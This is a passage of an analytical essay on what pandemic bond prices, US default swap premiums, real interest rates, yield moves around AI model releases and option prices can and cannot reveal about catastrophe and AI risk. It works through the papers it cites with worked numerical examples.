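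The Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021) explains that the World Bank and donor governments paid the coupons, so poor countries got the cover free. This subsidy should have distorted the price much less than the terrorism backstop does, because investors still stood to lose their own money. Investors had also handed over the cash in 2017, so there was no doubt that a claim would be paid. Early 2020 is therefore a fairly clean test of whether prices moved early enough to serve as a warning.

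Pandemic bond prices gave little early warning of COVID-19. Artemis reported that the bonds had hardly reacted at the start of February 2020, more than a week after China locked down Wuhan. By February 17, when China had over 70,600 cases, dealers had marked Class B down. On February 27, after outbreaks in Iran and Italy, Class B was quoted at 60 to 70 cents on the dollar and Class A just under face value, according to Claims Journal (2020). By March 11, Insurance Journal (2020) reported quotes below 10 cents for Class B and around 85 cents for Class A.

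The February price of 65 cents on the dollar implied only about a 35 percent chance that Class B would lose all its principal, ignoring interest and loadings. Claims Journal's report nevertheless concluded from the February prices that the outbreak was probably already a global pandemic. The price also depended on the contract's trigger, which required cross-border spread, growth in cases, minimum numbers of deaths and a 12-week wait.

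Much of the later fall in price followed news about that trigger. Artemis' *Pandemic cat bond price plummets on growing coronavirus threat* describes bids for Class B dropping from 45–55 cents to as little as 5 within a week, after the outbreak's spread met a second condition for payment. The danger to the world changed much less that week. The World Bank was also still clarifying the rules. According to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond*, the bank confirmed in early March that the outbreak had officially begun on December 31 and that at least one developing country had to be affected.

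When Class A was priced at 85 cents, investors were close to certain that they would lose money. The terms allowed a coronavirus to take only a sixth of Class A, so a certain payout would have left the bond worth about 83 cents plus interest. This makes Class A's price even easier to misread, because the 15-cent discount looks like a 15 percent chance of a payout.

By March 22 the World Health Organization had counted 292,142 cases in 187 countries and territories, and the bonds had still not paid. In April, case growth in developing countries first fell short of the bonds' trigger, then met it within days. The final payout was all of Class B and a sixth of Class A, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *World Bank pandemic bond triggers $133mn payout*. During those weeks, bondholders already knew there was a pandemic and were mainly uncertain about the result of the growth formula.

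During an earlier Ebola outbreak, the price of the bonds had fallen below its level of late February 2020. That outbreak killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the bonds paid out nothing because too few people died in a second country. The record therefore contains two price falls, only one of which was followed by a payout. It is also too short to test the estimated probability of a payout. Over the bonds' three-year life, the model's estimate of 9.44 percent a year implies a 26 percent chance of a payout on Class B, while the 13.5 percent a year inferred from the Class B coupon implies 35 percent. A single payout is almost no evidence for one estimate over the other.

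### Swaps on American government debt

A credit default swap is insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and if the borrower defaults, the seller pays the difference between the bond's face value and its market value. Without loadings, the chance of a default within a year is roughly

premium ÷ loss per dollar of debt

The payment on a credit default swap depends on the price of the borrower's cheapest eligible bond. For the United States, this has recently been a 30-year bond from May 2020 with a coupon of 1.25 percent. Interest rates rose after the Treasury sold it, and by the spring of 2023 it traded at about $55 per $100 of face value. If the Treasury had missed a payment by a few days, swap sellers might have owed about $45 per $100 of cover, even if the Treasury eventually paid every bondholder in full.

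The United States risks a technical default whenever Congress is slow to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing. *What does the CDS market imply for a U.S. default?* (Benzoni, Cabanilla and colleagues, 2023) estimates the implied probability of default in three of these standoffs. On May 1, 2023, one year of cover cost 1.77 percent of the amount insured. Dividing that by a loss of 45 cents on the dollar gives a probability of 3.9 percent. In the summer of 2011 the premium was less than half as high, but the expected loss was also smaller because the cheapest bond was much closer to its face value. A premium of 0.8 percent and a loss of 13 cents, for example, give a probability of 6 percent, which is the paper's estimate of the 2011 peak.

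Anyone who compared only the premiums would have thought the danger in 2023 was more than twice that of 2011, when it was probably about a third lower. The financial data company MSCI also found a lower probability than in 2011, in *The CDS Market’s View on US Default* (2023). Benzoni and Wernick (2025), in *The 2025 U.S. Debt Limit Through the Lens of Financial Markets*, extended the estimates:

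| Date | Implied chance of default within a year |
|---|---|
| Summer 2011, peak | 6% |
| October 2013, peak | 4% |
| 2022 | 0.3–0.4% |
| Late April 2023 | 4% |
| June 2023, after Congress acted | 0.2% |
| November 5, 2024 | 1% |
| November 6, 2024 | 0.35% |
| April 11, 2025 | 1.2% |

These changes are the best evidence in this market. The fall on November 6, 2024 came with the news that one party had won both the presidency and the Senate, which made a standoff less likely. Sellers' risk aversion may have changed a little overnight, but it is very unlikely to have fallen by two thirds.

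Benzoni and colleagues think the true probabilities of default were lower than the price of cover implied, because sellers charge extra for the risk of losing money when their other investments are also falling. Congress acted in time to avoid a default in 2011, 2013, 2023 and 2025. The chance of getting through all four standoffs without a default was 86 percent if the peak implied probabilities for those years were right, and 98 percent if they were ten times too high. Both chances are high, so the four outcomes cannot show which is closer to the truth, and there is no other useful test of whether the implied probabilities were too high.

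Ranking countries by the price of default cover was misleading. In May 2023, cover on the United States cost more than cover on Greece, Mexico or Brazil, according to Bloomberg's *US Default Insurance Cost Eclipses Brazil, Mexico as X-Day Nears* (2023). Part of the difference came from the deeply discounted American bond. The United States may well have been more likely than Mexico to make a late payment within a few months, but few investors thought it was closer to being unable to pay.

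Short-term Treasury bills allow a better comparison, since they have the same borrower and differ mainly in their repayment dates. On April 28, 2023, bills due in August yielded about 1 percentage point more than bills with nearby due dates, relative to a nearly riskless rate, because investors expected the government to run out of money that month. On May 1 the Treasury Secretary, who had better information, wrote that this could happen as early as June 1. By the next day, investors had corrected their estimate, and the extra yield had moved to bills due in June.

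### What else is in the premium

Swaps that insure against a US government default still cost something between standoffs. *A Macrofinance View of U.S. Sovereign CDS Premiums* (Chernov, Schmid and Schneider, 2020) reports that five-year cover peaked at about 1 percent a year during the 2008 crisis and has cost around 0.2 percent a year since 2014. If investors lost half of the face value in a default, a premium of 0.2 percent would imply one default in 250 years.

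Chernov and colleagues model a government that defaults only when neither higher taxes nor inflation can balance its budget. Default therefore happens in the worst economic conditions, when a dollar is worth most to the seller of default cover, so much of the premium pays for bearing risk rather than for expected losses. The model can produce premiums of up to 1 percent, as in 2008, but it doesn't explain how they change over time.

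Klingler and Lando (2018) offer a different explanation in *Safe Haven CDS Premiums*. Banks trade other derivatives with governments, which usually post no collateral, so regulators require the banks to hold capital against the risk that a government won't pay. A bank can reduce this requirement by buying credit default swaps on the government's debt. It may be willing to pay more than the protection is worth because the swap frees capital for other uses. Klingler and Lando estimate that this motive could account for more than half of all swaps on government debt.

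If swap premiums mostly measured default risk, they should move with the yields on the same government's bonds. Klingler and Lando find that they do so almost one for one for Italy, Spain and Portugal, but that changes in the premium do not significantly explain changes in yields for the United States, Germany and Japan. Swap premiums seem to be informative about default risk in countries in real trouble and much less so in safe ones, where other influences on the premium outweigh the small probability of default.

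Cover against a U.S. default may hardly trade in quiet years. *The Evolving Market for U.S. Sovereign Credit Risk* (2020), published on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics, found only 124 new trades involving American supervised institutions between January 2010 and June 2019, almost all of them before 2014. The steady 0.2 percent price since then comes from dealers' quotes with few or no trades behind them. Trading returned in 2023, when 178 contracts were traded in the busiest week. A contract on AI catastrophes might behave similarly, with prices based on trades during a scare and stale quotes the rest of the time.

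### Sellers who might fail in the same disaster

Deriving default probabilities from premiums also means assuming that the seller can pay. In *Credit Default Swaps Do Not Insure U.S. Debt* (2011), the think tank CEPR compared swaps on U.S. debt to a New York insurer's policy against a nuclear bomb on New York. It doubted that any seller would survive a true default, as opposed to a short delay in payment. If buyers expect to collect only half the time, a premium of 0.2 percent implies a default once in 125 years rather than once in 250. Correcting for the seller's charge for bearing risk lowers the estimated probability, but nobody observes the size of either correction.

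The law professor Richard Squire argues in *A Market for End-of-the-World Insurance?* (2012) that the comparison with a bomb is misleading, because a failed bank does not vanish. American law lets swap buyers seize a bankrupt seller's posted collateral ahead of its other creditors, so they would probably recover a good deal of what they were owed. Liberty Street Economics adds that before 2015 American institutions mostly bought this protection from institutions in other advanced economies, chiefly in Europe. Both points are persuasive for a technical default. But after a true American default, European banks might also be in trouble, and Squire himself allows that buyers may fear a breakdown in which courts enforce no contracts.

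Squire worries more that a seller will charge too little when the event it covers would bankrupt it anyway. Suppose a bank that would be bankrupted by a default sells cover against it, with a 1 percent chance of having to pay $450 million, an expected loss of $4.5 million. Its shareholders would lose everything in a default with or without the cover, so they gain from the sale even at a premium of $1 million, and the bank's other creditors bear the loss. An observer would infer from that premium a 0.22 percent chance of default. Squire found no direct evidence that banks were underpricing cover in this way. A mutual owned by AI developers could have the same incentive, since a catastrophe that triggered its policies might ruin its members too.

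Credit default swap prices implied a rising chance of default in the year before Greece defaulted in March 2012. On April 1, 2011, five-year cover cost 9.86 percent a year. Squire calculates that this implied a 12 percent chance of default within a year, using the 78.5 percent payout that buyers eventually received. If investors expected a payout of only 40 percent, the implied chance was 22.6 percent. By October 3, the price implied a 52 percent chance.

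Squire calls the April figure surprisingly low, and adjusting for risk would make it lower still. But an event with a 12 percent chance can still happen, so one default cannot prove that the estimate was wrong. The rise during 2011 did give warning five months before the default, but Greece's troubles were already well known. Sellers paid out about $3 billion without difficulty, but for about a week in March 2012 it was unclear whether they would owe anything. The industry committee that decides such cases first ruled that Greece's change to its bond terms did not count as a default. It declared a default only after Greece used those terms to force losses on its bondholders.

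## Evidence from interest rates and share prices

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that yields on US government debt should show whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon, for better or worse, even though investors don't buy this debt to insure against AI. They estimated in January 2023 that private investors held about $17 trillion of it, more than 250 times the size of today's catastrophe bond market.

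### Saving for a year that may never come

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Investors can observe it because the US Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

Someone with a spare dollar can spend it now or lend it for a year at a real rate r. If she spends it, she gains u′(C₀), the value to her of one more dollar when her spending is C₀. If she lends it, she gets 1 + r dollars next year, each worth u′(C₁), but they are useful only if she is alive, which has probability s. She also applies a discount factor, β, because she would rather enjoy things sooner. She lends more if lending is the better deal and less if it is the worse one, so the interest rate settles where

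u′(C₀) = β × s × (1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]

Here E means the average over the futures in which she survives. Economists call this the Euler equation, and it is the core of the argument that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) make in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. (The paper labels s the probability of death, but the equation works only if it is the probability of survival.)

If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to spending, and spending will certainly grow at a rate g, the equation becomes

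1 + r = (1 + g) ÷ (β × s)

With β at 0.99, growth of 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3.0 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the rate would be 31 percent, because people who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save. A 21.5 percent chance that everyone dies within the year would also raise the rate to 31 percent, even with growth at 2 percent.

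Smaller changes in what people expect are just as hard to tell apart:

| What people expect next year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3.0% |
| 3% growth | 4.0% |
| 2% growth, with a 1% chance of extinction | 4.1% |
| 2% growth, with a 1% chance that spending halves | 2.0% |
| 2% growth, with a 1% chance of each disaster | 3.0% |

Expecting a disaster that people would survive lowers interest rates, because people save to prepare for it. In the last row, the effects of survivable disaster and extinction cancel out, so the rate is the same as if there were no danger. Most of the harms that AI insurance or bonds could cover are survivable, so expecting them would lower interest rates, while fear of extinction would raise them.

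### What they concluded in 2023

To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. The figure was about 0.2 points in a larger sample of up to 89 countries, where they calculated real rates by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10 percent of the changes in rates.

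The direction of the result supports the theory, but the data come from ordinary economies, and a jump from 2 to 30 percent growth is far outside anything in the sample. To avoid outliers, the paper also drops cases where the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although it reports that including them mostly doesn't change the results.

They found almost no direct evidence that fear of extinction raises interest rates, so they rely on studies of individuals. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. These studies show that people invest less in a future they may not see, but not how many people would have to fear AI before interest rates moved.

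In the forum post, Chow and colleagues put a well-known forecast of AI progress into their model, with a 2 percent chance of transformative AI arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4 percent later. They assumed that such an AI would have a 15 percent chance of causing extinction and an 85 percent chance of bringing 30 percent growth. The model produced a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent without transformative AI. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent.

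They concluded that investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades or were badly wrong. They were most confident about the near term, since a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points to the interest rate. They also described their argument as only one of several models a forecaster should consider.

The most important result for a regulator is that raising the chance that transformative AI would cause extinction from 0 to 100 percent raised the model's interest rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. Even if the model is right and investors are well informed, the rate is therefore a forecast of whether AI will be transformative, with almost no information about whether people will survive it.

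### Bond yields when new models come out

Comparing yields shortly before and after AI news removes many slower influences on them. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) makes this comparison for major model releases. Its July 2026 update covers 30 dates of releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

Yields fell around model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some maturities, and stayed lower for at least six weeks afterward. The drop often began two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

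To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the many kinds of bond they tested, they found that a result as strong as theirs would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13 percent of the time for a 30-day window.

They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. The fall in yields was large and statistically significant only for the 17 that seemed to bring faster progress. It remained significant when any one release was removed, but removing some combinations of two or three made it insignificant.

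On the simplest theory, good news about AI should raise yields, so the result is puzzling. In the model Andrews and Farboodi use to interpret it, each release either cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

The second possibility is hard to believe. The yearly chance would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases, so it must have started at 2.9 percent or more. At that rate, the chance of extinction or limitless abundance within 30 years would have been about 59 percent in late 2022, but Chow and colleagues saw almost no sign of such expectations in the level of yields at the time.

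Comparing two bonds gives another reason for doubt. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the chance of extinction alone would not affect the ratio between their prices. But ordinary bonds gained relative to inflation-linked ones at maturities of nine years or more, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Investors may have expected AI to lower inflation.

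Other economists have proposed explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth:

- AI might enrich shareholders while threatening the wages of the people who hold safe bonds. In Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
- Rich households save a larger share of their gains, so an AI boom might create more savings than borrowers want.
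- Faster growth would make the government's debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the debt's value by $1.3 trillion, because tax revenue would grow much more than spending.

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US government default around the releases, which counts somewhat against the third explanation. But this insurance is thinly traded, so its price could easily fail to reflect a small improvement in the government's finances.

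Maresca has also produced the opposite result with different assumptions. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, because wealth will determine their share of what AI produces. This competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent.

A follow-up study, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of models that their developers keep private, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors might expect downloadable models to spread the gains more widely, or they might consider them more dangerous, and either belief would raise yields.

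The release studies are good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they don't show whether a new model makes investors more or less afraid.

### Why real yields have doubled

The 30-year real yield was 3.31 percent on December 3, 2026, according to *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). That is 1.7 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points and a 45 percent chance adds about 3, so the rise could mean that investors now put the chance between those two figures.

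But the rise has plenty of ordinary explanations. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported that large technology companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government was on course to borrow $1.9 trillion over the year. Central banks had stopped buying bonds, and investors expected them to raise short-term rates. By December, markets had fully priced in a Federal Reserve increase, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

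Some of this does reflect beliefs about AI. Companies borrow to build data centers because they expect AI to make money. Their borrowing would raise interest rates now, even if every investor were sure that AI was harmless and whether or not the investment ever paid off.

Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30 percent would be a large enough shock to outweigh other influences on interest rates. That is true if investors are confident the growth is coming, but the argument does not extend to small probabilities. In the worked example, a 1-in-200 yearly chance of extinction adds only about half a percentage point to the real rate. In 2022 alone, the 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

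Faster growth might not reduce saving. If people expected AI to lead to a $500,000 treatment that added 20 healthy years to a life, they would probably save more to pay for it. Chow and colleagues accept that valuable new goods could stop growth from raising interest rates, though the fear of extinction would still raise them.

### Profiting before the end

An investor who expects real rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds. A bond that makes a single inflation-linked payment in 30 years loses about 58 percent of its value when its yield rises from 1.6 to 4.6 percent. But she profits only if other investors come to share her fear while she can still spend the money.

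She might instead save less and spend more, but even a billionaire who spent everything would hardly affect a $17 trillion market. Yields could therefore stay low until millions of savers changed their plans. If so, yields reflect what ordinary savers believe rather than what the best-informed investors know.

Chow and colleagues reply that the bet fails only if extinction is sudden and the market does not see it coming. They add that a pessimist can gain without waiting for anyone to agree with her. For example, someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction within a year and borrows $10 at zero interest expects to repay $5 on average, so she should want to borrow at any rate below 100 percent.

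She should want to borrow, but a bank will lend her only a limited amount, and she will owe all of it if she is wrong. The reply is more convincing for a boom than for a catastrophe. If growth sped up over several years, informed investors would have time to make money and spend it, so low yields would be fair evidence that they do not expect such growth. Low yields are much weaker evidence that investors do not expect sudden extinction, because it would leave them no time to collect and spend their gains. Other bets on extinction have to pay out in advance for the same reason.

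### What AI share prices leave out

Share prices can reveal facts that officials want to hide. After the United States tested hydrogen bombs in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461 percent, while shares in producers of radioactive metals had not moved. He correctly concluded that the bombs contained lithium. His employer, the RAND Corporation, suppressed his paper on the subject.

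Alchian had a narrow question and a good comparison. The price of an AI company's shares depends on much more. Imagine a share that will be worth $200 if AI is very profitable, $50 if profits disappoint and nothing after a catastrophe. Ignoring interest and the charge for risk, all of these beliefs give a price of $125:

| Very profitable | Disappointing | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
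| 53% | 37% | 10% |
| 57% | 23% | 20% |

More capable AI could plausibly make both large profits and a catastrophe more likely, which would move investors down the table. The share price would stay the same even as the chance of catastrophe rose from zero to one in five.

Shareholders might also miss out on the profits if AI succeeds. Chow and colleagues point out that governments could take over a company with transformative AI, that some developers had promised to limit or give away their profits, and that an unlisted company might develop it first. In the last case, rapid AI progress could lower the share prices of listed competitors.

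Faster expected growth can raise or lower share prices, because it also raises interest rates. A share that pays a steadily growing dividend is worth next year's dividend divided by r − g, where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. If people strongly prefer steady spending, r might be 1 percent plus twice the growth rate. When growth rises from 2 to 3 percent, r then rises from 5 to 7 percent, r − g rises from 3 to 4 percent, and the share loses a quarter of its value. If the preference for steady spending were weak enough, the share would gain value. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting pattern around AI releases in either the S&P 500 index or the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, which could mean that investors learned little or that effects like these canceled out.

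### Crash probabilities from options

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. Two put options can isolate the price of a crash. If the share ends up below $50, the right to sell at $51 is worth exactly $1 more than the right to sell at $50. If those options cost $3.04 and $3.00 today, an investor who buys the first and sells the second pays 4 cents for a claim on $1 if the share crashes. (Between $50 and $51 she gets part of the dollar.)

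Suppose a claim that pays a dollar if the stock market crashes sells for 4 cents. If a dollar is worth twice as much to investors after a crash, the true chance of a crash is 2 percent, not the 4 percent that analysts often infer from the price. Neither figure shows what would cause the crash. If 1.9 points of the 2 percent come from disappointing profits and 0.1 points from a physical disaster, doubling the chance of the disaster raises the chance of a crash to 2.1 percent and the price of the claim to 4.2 cents. That change would be too small to distinguish from normal daily price movements.

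AI shares fell sharply in November 2026 without any such disaster. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (JRJ), in *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), linked the sell-off to worries that higher financing costs would slow investment in computing power. Anyone who treated the price of crash protection on those shares as a measure of AI danger could have raised a false alarm. They could also miss a real danger, because the developer's shares might hardly move if hackers used an AI model to cause the Lloyd's blackout and nobody identified them.

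Comparing companies that differ in their exposure to physical harm would be more informative. Chow and colleagues cite a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis in which American companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles lost more of their share value. News about interest rates or the economy would have affected more and less exposed companies alike, so the difference between them is better evidence of what investors feared. Another study of the crisis concluded that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war, but share prices are a poor measure of that risk if nobody could sell shares after such a war.

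For AI, a regulator could compare electric utilities whose control systems are easy to attack with similar utilities whose systems are well protected. If a new model turned out to be good at hacking and the vulnerable utilities' shares fell further than the others', investors probably expected real damage. The regulator could keep its list of vulnerable utilities secret, since publishing it would help attackers. The Cuban study likewise sorted companies using intelligence assessments that were secret during the crisis. The comparison would work only if investors had some idea of their own about which utilities were vulnerable, and if shareholders rather than customers would pay for an attack.
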